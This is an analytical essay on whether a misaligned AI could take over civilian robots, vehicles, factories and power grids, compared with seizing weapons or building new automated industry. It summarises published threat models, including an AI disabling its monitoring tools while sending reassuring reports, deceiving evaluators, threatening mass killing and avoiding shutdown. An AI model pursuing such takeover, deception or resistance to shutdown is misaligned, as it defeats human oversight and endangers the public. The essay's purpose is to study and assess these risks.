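# Could a misaligned AI commandeer civilian robots, vehicles, factories and grids?

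## What civilian automation is, and what a takeover would need from it

Civilian automation means non-military machines that act on the physical world under computer control, such as robotaxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots, factory arms, humanoid robots and the control systems of power grids. Researchers on AI risk have begun to ask what would happen if an AI system took control of them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US policy institute RAND, compares the world's robots to the arms and legs of a body, with AI as its possible future brain. Most of the hijackers it considers are criminals, terrorists and hostile states, but it also considers misaligned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do).

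A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A takeover means an AI gaining control over people that they cannot reverse. A misaligned AI would run on chips in data centres that depend on people. Technicians replace failed parts, utilities supply electricity, crews maintain the cooling and the buildings, and a few specialised factories make replacement chips. People who wanted to stop the AI could withdraw that work or cut the power. The AI would therefore benefit from controlling machines that could either prevent people from shutting it down or do the work it had relied on them for.

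### The machines and who controls them

Commands usually reach these machines through several layers. A computer on the machine makes fast decisions, such as when to brake. A site controller may coordinate the machines in one building. The top layer is the fleet operator system, the central servers and staff that dispatch, update and assist all of a company's vehicles or robots. Commandeering machines means taking control of them from their owners and redirecting them. How many an intruder could redirect at once depends largely on which layer the intruder controls.

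Driverless vehicles keep most moment-to-moment control on board. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its robotaxis drive themselves and contact remote staff only to request specific information. The staff reply with advice, which the car's software can use or discard. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, far too few to drive them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

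Markey had put the same questions to seven companies. The resulting report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, confirms that remote staff generally do not control the vehicle. Tesla is the main exception. Its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, though Tesla told the senator that they can begin direct input only when the car is stationary. Waymo has a much narrower tool for edging a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, and said it had never used it outside training. All seven companies gave assurances that the onboard system would ignore dangerous advice, but in at least one case it did not. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

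The limits on remote assistants don't necessarily apply to the people who write and release the driving software. Whoever controls software updates controls how every car that installs them drives. Vermeer and colleagues similarly warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. A hijacker could use a robotaxi to carry people or freight, block roads or cause crashes. But a robotaxi has no hands, so it can't maintain itself. Waymo's account of its operations includes mechanics, electricians, depot staff and people who get the cars ready for passengers.

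Delivery drones leave even less to the individual pilot. At Wing, Alphabet's drone company, software plans each route and the aircraft flies it. *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* (Blanks) describes remote pilots who oversee many flights at once across whole service areas, without a joystick or camera feed, while ground staff go out to any aircraft that needs handling. UPS's drone subsidiary described a stricter arrangement when it applied to fly from a remote centre, a request the US Federal Aviation Administration granted in *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023). Its aircraft fly preprogrammed routes that crew members cannot alter, and the remote pilot has four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land. A geofence, a virtual boundary around the route, keeps the drone on course, and a parachute deploys if the drone breaches it.

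US rules may push control further towards the operating company. A proposed regulation known as Part 108 would let companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without repeatedly asking for approval. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the regulation would move responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), staff would give high-level commands through automated systems, and industry groups complained that this effectively rules out flying by hand. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that federal officials were still reviewing the final rule on 3 December 2026.

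Delivery drones are modest aircraft. In the FAA's *Written Re-evaluation of the 2024 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2025), which covers deliveries in North Carolina, the typical drone flies 3 to 10 miles each way and stays below 400 feet. Wing's drones lower orders, most often coffee, on a tether and unclip them without landing at the customer's home, according to The Robot Report.

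Amazon had hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots in 2025. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from its robotics division on AI models that predict the movements of whole fleets, describes how they work. The floor is a grid of marked locations with permitted moves between them, and a central coordinator tells each robot to collect an object at one location and leave it at another. The robot can only move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. On storage floors it docks under a shelf unit and lifts it, and on sorting floors it carries one package at a time and ejects it from a small conveyor belt. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review of the field, also describes decentralised fleets, in which each robot evaluates tasks for itself and agrees on the division of work with its neighbours. An intruder who took over Amazon's coordinator could direct a whole floor, whereas a decentralised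 fleet has no single coordinator to take over. In either case the robots can only move loads around a building laid out for them.

Factory arms typically repeat a stored program, and engineers on site write or adjust most of these programs. Each arm has its own controller, a second controller coordinates the arm with the conveyors and clamps around it, and plant software above them schedules production. An arm can weld, paint, lift or assemble precisely, but only within its reach, with the tool on its wrist and the parts the line delivers. Manufacturers often have no company-wide fleet system like a robotaxi operator's, so control is more scattered, although they increasingly connect their plants to outside networks.

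Humanoid robots have two arms and, usually, two legs. Onboard software keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints, while its instructions may come from an onboard AI model, a server or a remote human operator. In principle a humanoid can walk to a workplace built for people and use the tools there, which none of the other machines can do. Vermeer and colleagues judge general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones because a hijacker can do more with them. Current humanoids fall well short of that versatility. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that manufacturers already ship humanoids, but Cotra calls them "not very useful right now". She suspects their software is the main obstacle, while Lee points to their hands, energy use and repair costs.

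Staff in a grid control room watch measurements from across the network and send commands to power stations and substations, where local equipment carries them out. Some of that equipment, such as the protective relays that disconnect a line after a fault, acts without waiting for the control room. The control system can raise or lower generation and connect or disconnect lines and whole districts, but it cannot move objects, so it could not replace a burnt-out transformer. It is still especially relevant to a takeover because the AI's own data centres need electricity.

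### Three routes to physical power

An AI could try to gain physical power in three broad ways. One is to seize weapons by taking control of military drones, missiles or the networks commanders use to direct them. Weapons give their holder immediate force, so armed forces guard them closely.

A misaligned AI could instead build new factories, robots and power plants that it controls from the start. It couldn't do physical work itself at first, so it would have to pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the early work. Cotra points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI gets humans to provide infrastructure for it. She also takes seriously a stranger scenario, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that such technology would come quickly.

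Or it could commandeer these civilian machines. They already exist in large numbers, and many already take orders over a network, but their owners chose them for particular jobs in particular places. Vermeer and colleagues write mainly about the damage that hijacked robots could do, and their worst cases are coordinated attacks on infrastructure. They do not ask whether an AI could also run an economy with the machines it had seized, which matters a great deal if the AI means to stay in power for more than a few days.

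The routes can overlap. An AI might use seized factories to begin building its own, or use weapons to protect them.

### What a takeover would need

Physical power covers three different needs, and a machine that serves one may be useless for another.

The AI would have to coerce people, or at least resist them. It could threaten harm, cut off services, or stop anyone from reaching the off switch. Hijacking a vehicle or blacking out a city might help.

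The AI would have to produce goods, because vehicles wear out, robots need spare parts, and any people it relied on would need food and medicine. Factory arms matter most for this, along with the suppliers and transport that bring them materials.

An AI that took over would have to keep its own hardware running. Cotra writes in a January 2026 essay that, merely to avoid powering down, AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace the power equipment that feeds their chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, Cotra writes, they could at first run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources.

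Cotra's essay proposes the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that has solved this problem completely. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, but Lee disputes her forecast. Whether an AI qualifies depends on its capabilities and on what people have already installed, so the number and kind of robots at work could be decisive. If people still built and repaired the power stations by hand on the day they died, even a very capable AI might not get robots into place before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative way around the problem.

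Self-sufficiency requires more than takeover does. Cotra links it to human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would also destroy itself. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. She and Lee also discuss AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work by following an AI's step-by-step instructions. In their example, the workers wear earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Both expect this to become possible well before machines can do everything themselves, but they disagree about how many workers it would take.

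Coercion can substitute for machinery, which complicates any comparison between the routes. With enough weapons, an AI might force people to run factories and power stations for it, but seizing many factories might still leave it dependent on the willing cooperation of the people who repair them.

Whether a misaligned AI would do better to commandeer civilian machines than to seize weapons depends on two questions. The first is whether civilian machines would give it more production. Weapons make nothing themselves but could be used to force people to work, so the answer depends on how much a seized factory would make without its usual staff and suppliers, and how much frightened workers would make at gunpoint. The second is whether civilian machines are less well defended. Defence includes how hard it is to keep control of a machine as well as to gain it, since an owner who loses control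 can often still walk up to the machine and switch it off.

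## The case that civilian machines would give a rogue AI physical power

The best arguments that an AI could commandeer civilian machines come from people making broader points. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warned US policymakers about robots that hijackers could turn against the public. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI takeover of any kind might unfold. Holden Karnofsky wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, to persuade sceptics that AI could win a conflict with humanity at all. Together they explain how an AI might gain control of many civilian machines and what it could do with them.

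### RAND's robotics insider threat

Vermeer and colleagues warn that a software update could put millions of robots in an adversary's service. They treat a robot as a computer that can act on the physical world, so whoever controls its software controls its movements. Hijackers already plant malicious code in computers, and Vermeer and colleagues expect that attackers will also be able to hijack future robots by giving malicious instructions to the AI models that control them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of the risks from AI systems with bodies, offers some evidence for this. It cites research showing that commercially available robots inherit a known weakness of language models, which is that people can use prompts to get them to break their safety rules.

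The RAND paper calls this a robotics insider threat. An insider threat is usually an employee or contractor who misuses access that an organisation has granted. A hijacked robot would be in much the same position, because its owner has already let it into the house, warehouse or power station. The paper does not cover robot armies that a hostile state builds and deploys itself.

Such an attack could grow very large if many robots shared a vulnerability, because a single attacker could reach all of them. If the robots could also carry out orders intelligently on their own, the attacker wouldn't need a pilot for each one.

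Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible attackers by the harm they could do. A lone criminal could use hijacked robots to stalk, extort or assault people and, at worst, to cause a mass-casualty event. An organised group could run a terror campaign or cause several such events. A hostile state could do anything from threatening leaders and their families to waging an insurgency or general warfare, with people, AI and robots fighting together. Their table covers only people who use AI, but the text places misaligned AI alongside the most capable states. Either might coordinate robots to destroy critical infrastructure, slow troop movements and terrorise the public. Recovery could also be slow, since the country might lack people trained to make repairs if robots had taken over much of that work.

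The paper also combines market data on mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones and concludes that the total far exceeds the US federal workforce, civilian and military. On that basis, officials who had to protect the public would be heavily outnumbered. The comparison is weak because it sets worldwide projections against the staff of one national government, leaves out state and local police, and relies partly on sales, which don't show how many machines are in working use. It also counts a small drone the same as a truck.

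Vermeer and colleagues are more persuasive about general-purpose robots. They note that a hacked humanoid could do far more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a robot with more skills also gives attackers more opportunities. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence. They write that a robot without that computing power is probably less useful to an attacker who has such an AI.

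They do not claim that today's robots could carry out the catastrophe they describe, which requires machines with that whole combination of abilities. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They think the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce those risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers AI more broadly, reports growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control, but finds their current capabilities insufficient for a full loss of control. It also describes assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than of empirical science.

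RAND researchers, including Vermeer, also tested how a government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

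Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down the affected machines but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers. Some wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, many of them junior. The exercises assumed that the AI had already taken control of the machines, so they are evidence of how prepared a government is, but not of how likely such an attack is to work.

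### Shulman's channels of takeover

Shulman told Patel that an AI could gain power through cyberattacks, control of robotic equipment, and bargaining with human factions. He puts cyberattacks first because the tools used to train, monitor and restrain an AI are software. An AI that took over the servers it ran on could disable those tools while people kept receiving reassuring reports. It could then prepare for open conflict without having to escape to another computer.

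Robots come in later, and their role depends on whether the AI can wait. In Shulman's scenario where it can, people keep building factories, computers and robots because their AI systems seem to be working well and because they fear falling behind rival countries. The AI takes over when people give an order to a largely automated military and the machines do not obey. Shulman adds that a country without such a military could still be in danger, since AI would be running its industry anyway.

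Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI complete access to every robot. Shulman replied that in his scenario people have already lost the contest over cybersecurity. AI systems would have designed the robots' software and could have made it vulnerable from the start. This would bypass many of the protections that robotaxi companies describe. For example, a car's ability to ignore bad advice from a remote assistant is of little help if the AI wrote the software that decides which advice to ignore.

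An AI might have to act sooner, perhaps because it expected people to discover it or a newer AI to replace it. It would then have fewer machines and need more help from people. It could steal money and hire workers, or offer advanced technology to governments that had fallen behind in exchange for land, labour and server farms. It could also threaten mass killing to deter anyone from destroying its computers. Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local allies made up most of the conquering force. Patel doubted that even a hostile government would accept such a bargain. Shulman described these methods as a portfolio and did not claim that any one of them would be decisive.

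Shulman expects less of existing machines than of future ones. In the first half of the interview, he told Patel that very capable AI systems could operate existing robots and other remotely controllable equipment "quite well". When Patel asked whether those robots were dexterous enough for much of the work, Shulman conceded that there were "not very many of them". He said industry was making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and mechanical hands were especially scarce. His solution was for AI to direct human workers, who would, among other things, convert car factories to make robots.

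Shulman's account only partly supports the idea that an AI could take over today's machines and sustain itself with them, because it mostly concerns a much larger stock that people have yet to build. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* similarly links many routes to AI takeover with control of new physical infrastructure. An AI that seized those new machines after people had built them for their own purposes would still be commandeering them, but one that directed the construction to suit its own plans would be closer to building a new industry.

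Shulman also sees serious obstacles for the AI. Large server farms are easy to identify and vulnerable to attack, especially early on. Until it could act openly, the AI would have to keep producing work that satisfied its human evaluators, including convincing plans for preventing robot rebellions. He called its position "astonishingly difficult" and put the chance of a forcible takeover at about one in four or one in five.

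### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In Shulman's scenarios, the AI has very advanced abilities. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AI systems no more capable than skilled people could still defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them.

He starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using a framework from Ajeya Cotra's earlier work on forecasting AI, he supposes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 elementary calculations, while running a copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running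 more copies with the same hardware, so their numbers could grow into the billions.

These copies would have no bodies, and people could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make the AIs' task harder, but he says they would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might get one by recruiting or threatening people, or by secretly using a company's own server farm. He expects companies to have AI operating large numbers of cars and robots already, so once the headquarters was strong enough to attack, people who tried to fight back might find that many of their own machines no longer worked for them.

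A large population of AIs would also remove one practical limit on hijacking, the shortage of human operators. Waymo has far too few remote staff to drive its cars, but with 300 million AI copies, there could be at least one for every car, drone and factory robot that accepted remote commands. More operators would not, however, give a machine hands or connect it to a network.

Karnofsky assumes the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, and he leaves the reasons for a later discussion. He describes his account of how they could avoid shutdown as speculative. Controlling civilian robots would make his scenario easier, but he says it isn't strictly necessary. His argument is therefore better evidence that an AI could manage a huge number of machines than that it would need to seize them.

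### The argument in five premises

Put together, these accounts support an argument with five premises. No one author defends all of them.

1. The machines exist. Vermeer and colleagues write of millions of robots in use, and include cars, drones and household robots. What matters is how many are of a useful kind, so counts of working machines by type could defeat this premise. Shulman's 2023 concession about robot numbers already weakens it for industrial work, though rapid growth since then could restore it.

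2. The machines are networked. An AI must be able to send them orders without getting a person to visit each one. This is plausible for robotaxis, delivery drones and warehouse fleets, which depend on central systems. It would fail for factories that run from isolated local controllers, and it would help the AI much less if owners could quickly cut the connection and leave the machines harmless.

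3. Owners guard the machines lightly. Shulman thinks cybersecurity is much worse than physical security. According to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, from a company with security services to sell, robot security has not kept pace with deployment. But *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that a vulnerability in one type of robot often doesn't carry over to another. That counts against a single flaw that opens every fleet at once, unless manufacturers come to share much of their software. Records of actual intrusions, the speed at which owners regain control, and safety devices that no remote command can override could all defeat this premise.

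4. A new controller can redirect the machines. Sending a robotaxi to a different street is easy, but getting a welding arm to repair a transformer is another matter. Perlo and colleagues point out that many existing industrial robots lack the autonomy and reasoning of newer AI agents. Better software might supply some of that, though it could not supply a missing hand. Trials in which robots attempt unfamiliar tasks bear directly on this premise, as does the time that factories need to change products.

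5. The machines produce what the AI needs. This premise has the least support. Vermeer and colleagues are concerned with destruction, while Shulman relies on human workers until there are many more robots. Evidence that machines soon break down without mechanics, or that seized factories cannot make their own essential parts, would defeat it. An AI that wanted to do without people entirely would face the stricter test of self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee discuss.

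An AI that wanted only to cause disruption could do without the last premise and would need only simple kinds of redirection. To stay in power by this route without forcing or persuading people to work, it would need all five premises to hold for machines that work together. At present, the machines that are easiest to reach over a network are not the ones that make things. Humanoids could eventually help close that gap, so the case depends heavily on how quickly they improve and how many of them people buy.

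## The rival cases for seizing weapons and for building new industry

An AI that could not wait for better humanoid robots might turn to weapons, which can already be used to coerce people without being adapted to a new task. The fullest argument that an AI would need them is in Turchin and Denkenberger's book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. It extends an older idea in AI safety that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and preserving themselves, because these help with almost any goal. The chapter adds militarisation to the list.

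Turchin and Denkenberger reason that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no limit in time, will come into conflict with others. Its creators can switch it off, governments hold most of the world's power, and other research teams might build a rival AI. An AI that sets out to dominate these opponents will beat one that does not, so they think any AI with such goals, even one that wants to help people, must act as a military power at least until it has won. They set aside AIs with more modest goals, which they expect to have little effect on world events.

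They define militarisation broadly, to include any instrument that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, along with the strategies for using it. They adopt the military theorist Clausewitz's view that a war aims either to change an enemy's will or to crush the enemy completely. They argue that these two kinds of war tend to merge, as they did in the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, because nothing changes an opponent's will as powerfully as a threat to its existence.

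By that definition, an AI that used a blackout to extract concessions would be militarising even if it never used a missile. The argument is good support for the claim that a power-seeking AI needs some means of coercion, but it doesn't show whether weapons or civilian machines would work better.

### Why a small arsenal could outweigh a large fleet

The strength of a threat depends on how much harm the other side expects if it resists, which the number of machines doesn't reliably indicate. If an AI hijacked 100,000 robotaxis, a government could tell people to stay off the roads while owners disabled the cars, so the threat would shrink every day. With a few seized nuclear weapons, it could destroy several cities within an hour, and officials would have to find and disable all of them before they could safely move against the AI's data centres.

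Shulman similarly told Patel that dealing with a power that can destroy your country is very different from dealing with a lone criminal. He also thinks people would have trouble deterring an AI, because it might not mind losing many of its copies as long as some survived with the means to rebuild.

Patel objected that better weapons do not always win wars, since the Taliban and the Viet Cong both outlasted American forces. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but legal and ethical limits kept them from suppressing the rebels. A hostile AI might ignore those limits, and he expects it could use phones and cameras to watch individual people. This matters for an AI that needs labour, because forcing people to run a power station takes much closer control than bombing one.

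Armed forces guard their weapons closely, and using them would have other drawbacks for the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that wars tend to be harder than those who start them expect, and that an AI that crashed during a war would lose control of its weapons.

### Armies and police that run on AI

An AI might not have to seize weapons if governments gave it control of them. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that rebelled early would struggle, because it would have to escape its creators and improve itself at the same time. An AI that cooperated with its owners would have fewer enemies and more help. Turchin and Denkenberger expect military projects to pull ahead, because the owners most interested in power over the outside world would probably be military. The AI could still turn on its owners after helping them win.

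In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shulman explained why an automated army would be dangerous even in a stable democracy. Democracies avoid coups partly because the losing side in an election expects decent treatment and another chance to win. They also depend on people who would refuse to join a coup, and AI could replace many of them. Wiblin added that the situation would be "extremely unstable" if all the equipment followed the same general's instructions, and Shulman agreed.

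Shulman wants automated forces to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers have a duty to do. He also wants them to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because a plotter could otherwise rewrite the software of a robot that refused to overthrow a government. Rival parties would audit the systems together, and a large majority of society would have to approve the principles the machines follow.

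That solution would make the machines harder to correct if their goals were wrong from the start, because they could refuse orders and resist reprogramming. Shulman accepts that the solution depends on solving misalignment first. He also said that the issue doesn't really apply to current systems, since armies do not yet have automated tanks, planes and robots that handle their own infrastructure and maintenance. The strongest version of the case for weapons therefore concerns future armies.

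### What weapons cannot do

Weapons produce almost nothing. A missile can't repair a transformer, and an armed drone can't make a computer chip. An arsenal also uses up fuel and spare parts, and technicians have to service it. An AI that seized today's weapons would therefore need people to do even more work for it.

Turchin and Denkenberger come close to conceding this when they consider an AI that stages a global catastrophe to eliminate its rivals. They say the plan might work provided the AI has an independent source of energy and a safe location. Shulman told Patel that an AI willing to risk mutual destruction would need equipment capable of rebuilding industry afterwards. That equipment would have to be very large unless the AI first developed better technology than today's. Until it had the equipment, the AI would still need workers, even if it used its weapons to force them to work.

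People who think mainly about weapons see today's civilian machines as a minor concern. Turchin and Denkenberger mention them only briefly, in a list of crude ways an early AI might cause a catastrophe, which includes a computer virus that affects all existing robots and provoking a nuclear war. They see hijacked robots as an improvised weapon and do not consider using them to produce goods.

### Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories

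New industry would solve the production problem and could also supply weapons. The obvious objection is that building it would take too long. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how long in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a May 2025 research note that they describe as rough. The title refers to a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

Their account has three stages. People first do physical work under an AI's direction. Robots then replace them in fully autonomous factories. Eventually, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. In the second stage, a whole set of factories would reproduce itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

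Davidson and Hadshar expect this to begin after AI has taken over much intellectual work, and to move more slowly. Companies have far less data on physical tasks than on office work, and millions of humanoid robots would take years to build, whereas companies can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as they have trained it. To work out the initial speed, Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can already control machines as well as people control their own bodies, and that the machines are no better than today's. They then estimate in two ways the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots and other machines takes to double.

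For the first estimate, they compare the value of a factory's equipment with the value it produces in a year. If a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can double the stock in a year. If it produces half as much, doubling takes two years. They then apply this to the whole of US manufacturing, which according to official statistics produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

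5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar print both figures in billions, but they must mean trillions. At $5.4 billion, the entire sector's capital would be worth less than six of the factories in their own example. The error does not affect the answer, which depends only on the ratio. Their summary also inverts the formulas for both estimates, though they divide in the right order in their calculations.

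They then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the figure leaves out labour, which is roughly half of the total cost. They think running the factories day and night would more than make up for the missing labour cost. They also think highly capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to about a year or less.

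Without the AI managers, the estimate would stay at around two years, so the result depends heavily on a judgement about systems that do not yet exist. The ratio is also crude, because manufacturing includes bakeries and drug plants, which cannot make factories, and leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that new factories need.

The second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that can do any physical job as well as a person. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that the robot does six times as much work, with a factor of three from working around the clock and a factor of two from matching the most productive workers. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months.

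Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why robots could not double every five months. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, owners would have to recover the cost of new factories in one year, and this charge would rise tenfold. Five-month doublings would also require finishing factories in weeks, when construction now takes one to two years. These problems largely disappear at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that cheap AI would replace the human planning and design work that goes into each robot. They give this method less weight than the first.

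Both methods give about a year, but Davidson and Hadshar are less definite in their conclusions. In the main text they say the first doublings might take "on the order of a year", but they end the appendix with "a few years". Either would be a sharp drop from the six years the world's robots most recently took to double. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, which makes the slower figure easier to believe.

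They expect growth to speed up later as people and machines learn to make robots more cheaply. The number of robots might double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. They think doubling could eventually take days or weeks, an estimate based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. That is much more speculative, and such later growth would do little to help an AI that is short of machines now.

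### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar speed from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His estimate is not fully independent of Davidson and Hadshar's, because they thank him for suggesting their first method.

Binder assumes that AI can do the intellectual work people do at a competitive cost, but that no other new technology appears. He argues that such an AI could also do physical work. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remotely controlled machines since the late 1940s. In his view, machines have lacked cheap and competent control. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours,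 or six weeks of running around the clock.

He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, to estimate how fast a whole economy of such machines could grow. The tables show what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelting, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The US government surveys businesses every five years, and the most recent detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. The entries are in dollars but follow physical quantities closely. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

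The growth rate comes from a method by the mathematician John von Neumann. An economy with only one industry shows how it works. Let a be the share of each year's output that the industry uses up as materials, and d the share that replaces worn-out equipment. Let k be the value of equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. If the industry reinvests everything that is left over, it grows at the rate

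g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

Suppose that for every dollar of output, materials take 50 cents and wear takes 10 cents, and that the industry needs 60 cents' worth of equipment. The remaining 40 cents buys new equipment, so the stock grows at about 67% a year and doubles in roughly a year. With 402 industries, growth also depends on the mix, because it stalls if the economy builds steelworks faster than power stations. Von Neumann's method finds the mix in which every industry can expand together at the fastest possible rate. In Binder's calculation, robots and computer chips replace workers and are among the goods the economy has to produce.

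Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about every year. The result would hardly change if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up such a small share of the total. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses most of its investment to replace old equipment. Building many more factories would help it little, since it would have no workers to staff them. An economy that could make its own workers could put nearly everything into growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer series, sets out the calculation. In May 2026 he revised its robot and computing figures to make them more realistic, and the growth rates fell moderately.

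Binder finds that doubling would still take well under two years after allowing for construction delays. In a later part of the series, he gives each sector its own delay and reports that the result does not change substantially. He thinks 2017 methods understate the speed in another way, because companies now spend money on offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems that an economy without workers would not need.

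Another objection is that raw materials could become too expensive. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output, and gold matters in electronics. Binder argues more generally that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. This argument is more convincing for iron than for scarce metals with few substitutes. He accepts that cheap oil would run out, and estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

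### Why the start would be slow

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the change from today's economy, using a simpler version of the tables with 71 sectors. In that model overall production takes several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Investors bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so prices rise at first and factories may hire more people. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production grows from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

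Binder argues that slow adoption by companies would delay the boom by a few years without preventing it. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled employees joining a firm than like the car or the railway, which needed new roads and tracks.

Binder agrees that regulation would slow this industrial growth, but he thinks the profits would be too large for every government to refuse. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China could build a much larger industrial base. He also argues that people freed from other work by automation could do the tasks that machines never learn, so production could still grow a great deal.

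The lead could turn into military power. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that an automated country would not need workers to build its weapons. Forethought's podcast conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, includes a claim that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology. An AI that could wait could therefore build industry first and then use it to make weapons.

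### Seized machines as a seed

In these models, civilian machines play a modest role as a starting point from which a larger automated industry could grow. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes investors who divert part of the economy's output every year into a fully autonomous sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Investing more makes the sector larger at any given time but does not change its long-run growth rate.

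The same arithmetic applies to seized machines. If an AI's industry doubled every year, starting with twice as many useful machines would let it reach any given size one year earlier. Starting with ten times as many would save a little over three years. That head start would matter little over several decades, but it could be decisive for an AI that expected people to attack it within months.

How much industry an AI could start from depends on which machines count as useful. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. They also expect owners to convert existing factories and equipment to making robots, which would give growth a much larger start. But most of those factories need workers, so an AI that seized one would get the equipment without the labour to run it.

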